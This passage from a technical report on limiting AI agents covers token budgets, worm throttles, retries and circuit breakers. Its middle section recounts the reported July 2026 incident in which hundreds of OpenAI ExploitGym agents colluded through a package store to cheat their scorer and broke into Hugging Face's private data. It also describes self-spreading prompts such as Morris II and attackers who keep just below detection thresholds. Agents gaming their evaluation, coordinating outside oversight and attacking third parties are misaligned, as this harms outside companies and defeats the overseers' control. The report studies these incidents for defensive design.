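| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
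| Growth of the input | 10,000 tokens from one turn to the next, or three times the first input if the growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | Five turns in a row with tool calls, three calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a recorded attack cannot react to a limit, and any attack that goes on long enough will eventually reach a cap on the total. The more useful results are how much the victim paid before the limits stopped the attack and how often the limits interrupted legitimate work.

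The growth limit did the most to keep down the cost of attacks. The simplest attack cost $0.022 before it ended with all four limits in place, compared with $0.151 without the growth limit. The growth limit also stopped only two of 1,050 normal runs. The runtime's limits blocked 23 of 25 live attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

The limit on tool use was much too tight for longer tasks. The researchers tried it on 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then changed the rule to depend on how fast the input was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks and still stopped all the recorded attacks, although the $0.10 cost cap cut off seven of the tasks.

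### Attackers who stay just below the threshold

An attacker who suspects a limit can try to stay just below it, a tactic called threshold-hugging. The adaptive attack in the study starts with short answers. If the agent calls again, the attacker assumes the last answer was within the limit and makes the next one longer, while keeping a safety margin. This does less damage per turn but lets the session last longer. Total damage was still much lower, with a median adaptive session costing $0.083, compared with $1.29 for the simplest attack.

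Zhang and colleagues also wrote attack sequences using exact knowledge of the moderate settings. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens a turn, one token short of triggering the growth limit. The third turn exceeded the limit on input size, by which time the session had cost $0.103. The most expensive of seven such sequences cost $0.105. An attacker who keeps growth low needs more calls to do the same damage, and one who makes few calls needs longer replies, so either approach uses up another allowance.

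The attacker can still spend the whole budget. Four limits together keep the loss in one session close to $0.10, but they do nothing about an attack on a thousand sessions, which needs a cap across all of them. The researchers calculated these results from sequences they had written themselves, so a live attacker might find combinations they did not try.

### Checking the budget before the call

The cost went over the $0.10 cap because the runtime checked spending only after each call. This check can only stop the next call, so a single agent can overshoot by up to the cost of one call. That call is often the most expensive of the session because the input grows as the session goes on. If ten agents share a budget, each may have a call in progress when the money runs out, so together they can overshoot by up to the cost of ten calls.

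The alternative is to reserve money before spending it. The runtime calculates the most a call could cost from the input length and the maximum reply length. If the budget can't cover that amount, the runtime refuses the call. Otherwise it sets the amount aside, makes the call and returns any unspent money to the budget. Spending can't exceed the cap as long as no call costs more than its estimate.

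Khan built a budget of this kind as a library for the Rust programming language. In a test with a retry loop and a $0.02 cap, five existing set-ups went over the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. Three of the five capped the number of steps, and the other two checked the cost only after each call. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they count for little more than one observation. The library also stayed within the cap in 160 more runs with varying degrees of randomness.

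Khan chose Rust because its compiler can reject code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after handing it to a sub-agent. These checks added nothing for a single agent, because a four-line Python counter using the same estimates also never exceeded the budget.

The Rust compiler helps when sub-agents share a budget. Khan gave three sub-agents 60 units, and each tried to make a call that cost 23. In a careless Python version, all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69, the same mistake as in AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers. A second Python version stayed within the budget by using a lock, which let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. A careful programmer can therefore enforce the same cap in Python, but code with the first version's mistake does not compile in Rust.

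The remedy has several limitations:

- The library reserves far more than most calls cost. In a trial with a $0.05 cap, it completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest with almost a fifth of the money unspent. A call cost about $0.0018 on average, but the library set aside more than five times that.
- Reasoning models produce hidden text that providers charge for, and the limit on reply length may not cover it. The estimate is then no longer a maximum. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main cap for these models.
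- None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so their developers would have to rebuild or wrap the library.
- The design directly addresses only the 12 entries about missing budget controls. For the other mechanisms it limits the bill but leaves the fault in place.

### Fixed and progress-based budgets

A fixed cap stops an agent that has nearly finished at the same point as one that is making no progress. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing more money as the agent made progress. Each task had ten milestones, which the runtime checked without relying on reports from the agent or the tool. The agent's limit started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten, which left some money for writing the final answer.

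Agents running Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model, attempted 24 tasks under each policy. With the fixed $0.10 cap, they completed 13 tasks, and the cap interrupted nine others. With the progress-based budget, they completed 22, and the budget interrupted none. The average cost per session was $0.099 with the fixed cap and $0.113 with the progress-based budget.

These results show that $0.10 was too little for many of the tasks, but not that checking progress was better than raising the fixed cap, because the researchers did not test a fixed cap of $0.16. The argument for checking progress is that an agent stuck at the third milestone never gets the extra money, whereas a higher fixed cap would let it waste the full $0.16.

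The order of the runs also mattered. When the fixed-cap session ran first, the agent completed four of 12 tasks. When it ran second and could benefit from cached input, the agent completed nine of 12. Eight of the nine tasks that only the progress-based budget completed came from pairs in which the fixed cap ran first. With 24 tasks and one model, the size of the progress-based budget's advantage is uncertain. A weakness of dollar budgets is that the same task can pass or fail depending on whether the agent gets a caching discount.

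### Bounded Autonomy and its recovery pool

If each subtask has its own budget, the system needs a rule for when one runs out. An attacker can obtain more money by causing failures if each failed subtask gets a fresh budget, but a single fault can end the whole task if it gets nothing. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one small reserve shared by all retries.

Before the work starts, a trusted program outside the agent divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones. Each subtask gets a single token budget, based on what similar work used in normal runs plus a margin. Restarting, replanning or renaming the subtask does not renew the budget. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, which reserves the maximum number of tokens a model call could use before it runs and returns the unused tokens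 afterwards. The next subtask opens only when the trusted program has confirmed the result of the current one, for instance by looking up an order in the company's database.

The recovery pool holds 10% of the total token cap. With a cap of 300,000 tokens, ordinary work could use 270,000 and all recovery attempts combined could use 30,000. When a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault, the program freezes it and checks which actions have already taken effect, to avoid, for example, repeating a payment. The program may then allow a recovery attempt. A task can have three attempts in total, and the pool does not refill, even after a successful recovery.

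Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks with two 2026 models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same subtasks and a limit on steps, but no token budget. Without an attack, the design made little difference. Both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen, while with DeepSeek the new design completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%. Token use differed by less than 2%.

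Under attack, the results depended on the method. These are the figures for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens used, comparison agent | Change in tokens with Bounded Autonomy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | −77% | 3 percentage points fewer |
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | −23% | 43% instead of 57% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | −5% | 48% instead of 43% |

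The design works best against a sudden flood of text. Against repeated padding, it saved fewer tokens and completed noticeably fewer tasks. The timeout attack added few tokens, so there was little to save.

Across the three attacks, agents completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it, because most interruptions became failures when there was no pool. Agents with the pool used less than 40% of it on average, so a reserve of 10% was enough for these attacks.

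The design suits routine work that a company can divide into subtasks and check in a database. It is harder to apply to open-ended research or programming, where nobody knows all the steps in advance. The experiment does not show how much the elaborate accounting contributes, because Chen and colleagues did not compare their design with a fixed cap on tokens. The gateway can also limit the length of tool results, which may explain part of the saving when those results are very long.

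## Limits on contact with new machines and other agents

Rate limits and budgets restrict how much an agent does, but most don't restrict how many machines or other agents it contacts. A fault that spreads between systems can do far more damage than one confined to a single system, so some controls apply only when one system contacts another for the first time. Security researchers developed these controls more than twenty years ago against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine with little or no human help.

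### The virus throttle

An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas a healthy machine makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002), written at HP's research laboratory in Bristol, therefore proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines, a control known as the virus throttle.

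Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and a queue of waiting requests. When a program tries to open a connection, the throttle follows three rules:

1. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes through at once.
2. If the destination is not on the list but the list has a free place, the connection goes through and the destination joins the list.
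3. Otherwise, the request joins the queue.

Once a second, the throttle releases the first request in the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination then replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest entry to make room for one new contact.

A machine can connect to familiar destinations without limit and to about one new destination a second. If a web page draws on three new servers, the first connection opens at once and the third waits two seconds at most. Normal use often involves no more than one new contact a second, so most requests don't wait. When the throttle does slow a legitimate program, the delay is usually a second or two, whereas a control that dropped connections would break the program.

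A worm that tries 100 new addresses a second reaches only about one each second, and the other 99 requests join the queue, so the queue's length can serve as an alarm. Twycross and Williamson found that the queue rarely grew beyond a handful of requests in normal use, and they set a limit of 100. When the queue reaches that length, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts without waiting for an administrator. Williamson later designed a similar throttle for email, since a virus that spreads by email sends messages much faster than a person does, and to many different addresses.

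### How quickly the throttle stopped worms

If a worm tries s new addresses a second, the queue grows by about s − 1 requests a second and reaches 100 after 100/(s − 1) seconds. The table compares this estimate with some of the times Twycross and Williamson measured. They used two real worms, Nimda and SQL Slammer, and a harmless test worm whose speed they could set.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Estimated time to block | Measured time to block | Connections let through |
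|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.8 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The estimate fits the slower worms well, but the faster ones filled the queue much sooner than estimated. At a steady 200 attempts a second, a worm would make only four attempts in 0.02 seconds, so the attempts must have come in bursts. Nimda's rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 120 a second in one place and about 200 in another. Either way, the throttle stopped Nimda long before a person could have reacted.

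The throttle lets slower worms spread further. A worm trying two new addresses a second would run for about 100 seconds before the throttle blocked it, and a worm trying one a second would never trigger the alarm.

The evidence on false alarms is encouraging but limited. Several researchers ran the throttle on their own machines and reported no loss of performance. Early results from a larger trial on a shared gateway were similar. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic from many machines on HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle, which let most of it pass without delay and flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. They call these results preliminary and do not say how long the delayed connections waited. The traffic also came from one company in the early 2000s, so a limit of one new contact a second may not suit other networks or later software.

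In the tests, the worms ran on Windows inside a virtual machine and the throttle ran outside it, in the host Linux system, so an infected Windows system could not easily switch the throttle off. But a worm that gained full control of an ordinary computer might be able to disable a throttle installed on it, just as an agent might reset an action counter kept in its own program.

### Why slower contact means slower growth

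Suppose each infected machine tries s new addresses a second, and a fraction v of all addresses belong to machines that the worm can infect. Each infected machine then infects β = s × v others a second. While most vulnerable machines are still healthy, the number infected after t seconds is approximately:

**infected machines = initial infections × e^(βt)**

The number doubles every 0.693/β seconds. Growth slows later, when more and more attempts reach machines that the worm has already infected.

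For example, suppose a worm tries 100 addresses a second and one address in 100,000 is vulnerable. Then β is 0.001 a second, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 12 minutes. After two hours, one infection has become about 1,340. If every machine has a throttle that lets through one new contact a second, β falls to 0.00001 and the doubling time rises to 19 hours. After two hours, the worm has probably not infected a second machine. Cutting the contact rate by a factor of 100 reduces the expected number of infected machines by a factor of more than 1,000, because the rate is in the exponent.

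This calculation ignores the alarm, which would block a worm this fast within about a second. It shows how much slowing alone can achieve when people need hours to respond. Real worms have spread far faster than this example. Twycross and Williamson cite an estimate that SQL Slammer infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes in January 2003. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines would have doubled in less than two minutes on average.

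### Why partial deployment helps little

If only some machines have a throttle, the worm still spreads at full speed from the others. Suppose a share p of the vulnerable machines have throttles, and each throttle cuts the contact rate to a hundredth. A newly infected machine then has a probability p of being slow and 1 − p of being fast, so the average growth rate is:

**β × [(1 − p) + p/100]**

For the worm in the example, this gives the following times:

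| Share of machines with a throttle | Doubling time | Time from 1 to 1,000 infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 50% | 23 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 75% | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |
| All | 19 hours | 8 days |

Throttling half the machines only doubles the time the worm needs to spread. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds over a week, much more than raising it from zero to 90%. The extra two hours from half coverage could still be valuable if an organisation can shut down the vulnerable service in that time, but otherwise the worm reaches the same machines later in the day.

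Twycross and Williamson tested partial deployment of throttles by releasing the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines, repeating each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines changed this time only slightly. With throttles on three quarters, the worm infected about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on all 16, it could not spread. The network was very small, so the exact thresholds would not apply elsewhere, but the pattern fits the model.

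Reducing network traffic required throttles on fewer machines than reducing infections did. Throttles on a quarter of the machines cut the worm's traffic by about 25%, and throttles on half of them cut it by more than half. Some worms did much of their damage by overloading networks, so a partial deployment can help by easing congestion even if it doesn't prevent many infections.

Machine owners also have little reason to install a throttle for their own protection, because it stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it. The owner puts up with the delays for everyone else's benefit. An organisation can avoid this problem by putting the throttle on a gateway that all its machines use to reach outside networks. Twycross and Williamson's software can run on a gateway because it keeps a separate list and queue for each address. However, a gateway can only throttle traffic that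 passes through it, so a worm could still spread at full speed among the machines behind it.

### Prompts that spread between agents

A self-spreading prompt is text that leads an AI agent to pass the same text on to other agents. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a test environment. The worm exploits models' tendency to follow instructions they read, so it doesn't need a flaw in the operating system.

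The growth model applies here too. In this case, β is the number of new agents that each affected agent contacts per unit of time, multiplied by the chance that a recipient passes the text on. A limit on new contacts reduces the number of agents contacted. The chance of passing the text on could be close to 1 if a company's agents run on similar models, because a shared blind spot would let the same prompt work on most of them. Reid and colleagues' fraud-detection example describes a blind spot of this kind.

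Instructions can also spread when no attacker has written them. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI recruited one another to attack another company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel, each meant to work alone, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. But the agents all got software packages from the same internal store, and they found they could leave messages there for one another.

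METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning to reconstruct what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

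The agents mostly discussed how to fool the program that scored their work. Some searched for clues about the scoring program in data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early on 11 July, one of them gained access to private data there, and others copied the method. About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack at that point, and the share soon rose above 90%. About 700 agents joined in all. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined to help the other agents and their shared effort to cheat the scoring program.

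These figures are somewhat uncertain because METR had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to sort the material, and it caught those agents making mistakes. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report does not cover whether a rate limit would have prevented the attack.

### What a limit on messages would have to count

A virus throttle on each agent would probably have missed this exchange. A worm has to contact each new victim, but these agents posted to a shared board that others found on their own. In the network traffic, each agent kept connecting to the package store, a destination it had already used.

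A separate rate limit for each agent would not have helped much either. The 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages and files over up to five days, an average of about 58 each. Some agents sent far more than others, but a limit of one message a minute would have let the average agent send all 58 within an hour. Only a limit shared by all the agents would have restricted the total.

The agents could store only short pieces of text, so they split each file into many entries, often hundreds or thousands. METR counted about 1.2 million entries for the 70,000 messages and files. A token bucket that allowed each agent a burst of 10 entries and then 6 a minute would barely have slowed a short message. A file of 200 entries would have taken about half an hour, and one of 2,000 entries more than five hours, so the limit would have hindered the sharing of tools more than the sharing of ideas.

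Such a limit might also have had little effect on legitimate work. The store's cache held about 20 million files and folders. After a first inspection, METR judged that, apart from the messages, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use and most of the rest came from other attempts to cheat. This resembles the gap between healthy and infected machines that made the virus throttle possible. However, METR based the estimate on a small sample chosen by an AI model, and nobody has tested such a limit on these agents.

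When the list of messages on the board grew so long that it was awkward to read, some agents set up separate mailboxes, which others then copied. A limit on one channel could similarly push the conversation elsewhere. METR found that the agents had already used several other channels, although the main board carried the great majority of their messages.

The number of agents running, and how long each could run, may have mattered more than how fast they sent messages. Between the third and sixth hours, the number of agents posting rose only from 53 to 76, much more slowly than in the first three. It climbed again when OpenAI's researchers launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that agents were more likely to join the board when they could use more tokens for reasoning. Agents with harder tasks were also more likely to join. Of the test's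 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Smaller budgets for tasks that appeared impossible would therefore have left agents less time to find one another.

The end of the attack also suggests that the number of agents mattered. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but it doesn't know which. Activity on the board then fell sharply, though the loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason, since the attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the scorer by then. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

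### Volume as a warning sign

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

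The agents' activity then became heavy enough to crash the store late on 4 July. During the recovery, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff replaced the store, closed the weaknesses they had found, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

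The crash shows that high volume can reveal a problem, but this signal came late and by accident. An alarm set well below the volume that caused the crash could have prompted an earlier investigation. An alarm alone would not have been enough, since staff had received a more specific warning a week earlier and let the run continue. The virus throttle avoids relying on staff to act by blocking connections automatically, which is easier to justify when false alarms are rare and the first response is only a short delay.

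The number of messages can also stay flat while the danger grows. In a review of one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate hardly changed, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. An alarm based only on the number of messages would have missed this change.

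Security alerts, rather than a simple count of actions, uncovered the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, when a security tool reported unusual activity involving access rights on OpenAI's own systems. It linked its agents to the attack the next day.

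OpenAI now plans to monitor traffic volume on approved network connections, alongside checks for intruders and stolen data. It is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. Its monitors of the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says that these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July breach if they had been running then. The company based that claim on its own review of a known incident, which is easier to detect in hindsight than a new one is as it happens.

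Even if everything works as planned, an hour can pass between detection and a pause. The message board carried an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour. A cap on the agents' combined traffic could have reduced the number sent while staff decided what to do.

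## Retries, cool-downs and circuit breakers under heavy load

A service that is overloaded or enforces a rate limit refuses some requests, often with HTTP 429, the standard reply to a client that has sent too many. A client here is any program that sends requests, including an agent's runtime. The load falls if clients wait after a refusal, but immediate retries increase it when the service can least handle more. A fault that would have lasted seconds can then last for hours.

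### How retries multiply

Programs retry failed requests automatically because many failures are brief. This causes trouble when several layers of a system retry independently, because the attempts multiply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes a web page whose code calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded, one click can produce four calls to the front end, 16 to the back end and 64 to the database. In general, if *n* layers each make *a* attempts, one click can produce *aⁿ* database requests.

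Retries can also build up with only one layer. In another of Google's examples, a service can answer 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100, an overload of 1%. It refuses 100, which clients retry a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so it refuses 200. The next second it refuses 300. At that pace, the service would be receiving 6,000 retries a second after a minute.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. Google's *Handling Overload*, from the same handbook, recommends that this be the layer directly above the one that refused the request. If that layer stops retrying, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", so the layers above it do not retry either. One click then produces at most four database calls instead of 64. Clients should also distinguish temporary errors from permanent ones, because a malformed request will fail however often a client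 sends it.

### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed request, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. This gives the service more time to recover. But if many clients' requests fail at the same moment and the clients follow the same schedule, they all retry at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 clients lose their connection at once, and the service can answer 100 requests a second. All 1,000 retry after 1 second, and 100 succeed. The other 900 retry together at 3 seconds, the remaining 800 at 7 seconds and the remaining 700 at 15 seconds. By then the service has answered only 400 requests, and it has been idle most of the time between bursts.

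Jitter fixes this by making the waits random. If each client picks a random wait of up to 16 seconds, about 63 requests arrive each second. The service can answer them all, so every client is served within about 16 seconds, but the average client waits 8 seconds before its first retry. Attackers can also exploit predictable waits.

Cool-downs need jitter. If an alarm pauses 500 agents for exactly five minutes, all 500 resume in the same second. Giving each agent a random extra delay of up to a minute would bring them back at about eight a second.

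*Good retry, bad retry* points out that backoff only delays the extra load when new requests keep arriving. Suppose users send 1,000 new requests a second to a service that is down, and each request gets four attempts, with waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds in between. After seven seconds, the service receives 4,000 requests a second, because the second, third and fourth attempts of older requests arrive along with the first attempts of new ones. With longer waits, the load would still reach that level, only later.

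A fixed group of agents is easier to slow down than a growing one, if each agent waits for a reply before doing anything else. If 100 of these agents each wait 10 seconds between attempts, together they send at most about ten requests a second. That limit no longer holds if a scheduler keeps starting new agents while the old ones wait.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits the number of retries, and Google uses two together. Each request gets at most three attempts, because one that has reached an overloaded server three times probably won't succeed on the fourth. Each client also tracks what share of its requests are retries and stops retrying when that share reaches 10%. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level, and adding the 10% limit reduces that to about 1.1 times.

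A program can limit retries to a small share of its requests. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the example of a program that sends 5,000 requests a second and limits retries to 2%. If the service it calls fails completely, the program adds only 100 requests a second. A token bucket can enforce such a limit by giving out tokens only for retries. Google suggests a fixed limit for each server process, such as 60 retries a minute, which can keep a capacity shortage from growing into a global cascading failure.

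Once the retry budget runs out, the client gives up on requests that another attempt might have saved. This drawback is usually worth accepting, because few requests need a retry when only a few servers are overloaded, and retries rarely help when most servers are.

### Throttling by the client

A service can spend much of its capacity just refusing requests. For a quick lookup in memory, a refusal can take almost as much work as an answer. Google therefore has clients hold back some requests before they reach the network. Each client keeps two counts for the last two minutes: the requests its application tried to make and the requests the service accepted. It then refuses each new request at random, with this probability:

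**chance of refusal = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))**

The constant K, usually 2, sets how many requests a client may attempt for each one accepted before the client starts blocking some of them itself. With K at 2, if the application made 1,000 requests and the service accepted 300, the client blocks each new request with probability (1,000 − 600) / 1,001, or about 0.40. About 600 of the next 1,000 requests then reach the service, and if it can still accept only 300, it has to refuse the other 300.

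With K = 1.1, the chance rises to about 0.67, so only about 330 requests reach the service, which refuses about 30. This wastes less of the service's capacity, but Google generally prefers K = 2 because clients then detect a recovery sooner. Even when the service has accepted nothing, about one request in 1,000 still gets through to test it.

Google reports, without giving measurements, that the method works well in practice and keeps request rates stable. It also warns that the method may work poorly for clients that send requests only occasionally. A new sub-agent, for example, has no request history, so the formula sets its chance of refusal to zero and its first request always goes through. A thousand new sub-agents would therefore send a thousand requests to a service that is already failing. A shared gateway that kept one pair of counts for all of them would avoid this.

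### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service altogether. It has three states:

- **Closed.** Calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open.** After too many failures, say half of the last 20 calls, the breaker refuses every call immediately for a cool-down of perhaps 30 seconds.
- **Half-open.** After the cool-down, the breaker lets one or a few test calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again for another cool-down.

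The names come from electrical circuits, where a closed circuit carries current and an open one does not.

The main objection is that a breaker can turn a partial fault into a total one. Suppose a database spreads its customers over ten machines and one fails, so about 10% of calls fail. If the breaker opens at a 5% failure rate, it also cuts off the 90% of calls that would have succeeded. When it tests the service with a single call, that call has a 90% chance of reaching a healthy machine, so the breaker will probably close and soon open again.

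Without a circuit breaker, a fault that affects a few requests can make most requests fail. In an example from Google, a service has 1,000 threads, each of which can handle one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, most of which take a tenth of a second, so only about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests start to hang, and the service waits 100 seconds before giving up on each. The hanging requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so they take up nearly all of the 1,000 available, and about 80% of all requests fail. The failure rate would stay near 5% if the service stopped sending requests to the part that hangs, or gave up on hanging requests sooner.

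A separate breaker for each machine would also contain the fault, because only calls to the broken machine would stop. But the client would then have to know which machine holds which data. If the machines are interchangeable, avoiding the ones that return errors puts more load on the others and can make them fail too, a snowball effect that Google warns about. For example, ten servers running at 80% of capacity can lose two and still cope, with the remaining eight at 100%. Losing a third server would put the other seven at 114%, and they would begin to fail.

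Client-side throttling is gentler than a circuit breaker. In the database example, where the service accepts 900 of 1,000 calls and K = 2, throttling would refuse no calls, because it begins only when the service accepts less than half. A breaker is still the better choice for an agent's riskier tools. If one in ten payments returns an unclear result, stopping all payments for half an hour may be less trouble than sorting out duplicates afterwards.

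### When overload outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a brief shock pushes a system into overload, and the system stays overloaded after the shock has passed. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) as a common framework for outages that look very different. They treat the feedback loop that sustains the overload as the root cause, because many different shocks can start the same loop. Such loops can involve retries, caches, slow error handling or how a system distributes load, and Brooker (2021) describes this list as "just scratching the surface".

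Retries can keep a service overloaded after the fault that caused them is over. Suppose Google's service with a capacity of 10,000 requests a second needs a fifth as much work to refuse a request as to answer one. Clients normally send 9,000 new requests a second, which the service can handle. Then a short fault adds 6,000 retries a second. The service now uses so much capacity on refusals that it can answer only 8,750 requests a second. This is fewer than the 9,000 new ones, so the number of retries keeps growing.

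With 4,000 retries a second instead of 6,000, the service could answer 9,250 requests a second, and retries would dwindle. Above 5,000 retries a second, they would grow, and the problem would get harder to fix. Starting from 6,000, they would reach 20,000 a second in about 12 seconds if clients never gave up, and new requests would then have to fall below 6,000 a second before the service could catch up.

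Once a system is overloaded, bringing traffic back to its normal level may not help. Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 750, which recovers from an overload only when the load falls below 500. A rate limit set at the normal load may therefore be too high to end the overload.

A cap on retries can remove the danger. If each request can lead to at most A attempts, and the service keeps its full capacity, retries cannot sustain an overload as long as:

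**normal load < capacity / A**

With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and three attempts per request, the safe load is 333 requests a second. With a 10% retry budget, it is about 909. A normal load of 750 would therefore be at risk with three attempts per request but safe with the retry budget. These limits no longer hold if the overload also reduces capacity, for example by crashing servers. Google describes a service that works at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only 10% of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load may have to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart.

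Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

### How common metastable failures are

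Huang and colleagues looked through hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty updates, helped to trigger about 45% of the public cases, and surges in load helped to trigger about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Operators reduced the load directly in over 55% of cases, and some also restarted servers to clear their queues. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

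The sample can't show how often such failures happen, because companies tend to publish reports only on severe outages. The reports also left out details, so the researchers had to use their own judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. The finding that retries are the most common reason these failures persist is better supported, because many of the operators themselves described the retries.

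The researchers also caused such failures on purpose. In one experiment, clients sent about 6,200 requests a second to a small database. They gave up on a request after three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the processing power of the main server:

| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
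| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients were soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database still hadn't recovered when the test ended after 500 seconds. A change of one second or two percentage points was enough to cause the collapse, so an operator who has seen a system survive one shock can't assume it will survive a slightly larger one. Cutting the load by about 30% beforehand prevented the collapse.

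An overload can sustain itself without retries, as it did in the Twitter case. During a load test, requests piled up in memory, and the servers spent more time clearing memory that programs no longer needed. This slowed the real work, so more requests piled up. Operators reduced the load several times, but the success rate kept falling even when the load was below its level before the test. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

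### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services around the world. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields to Service Control's database. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed each time it tried to read the policy.

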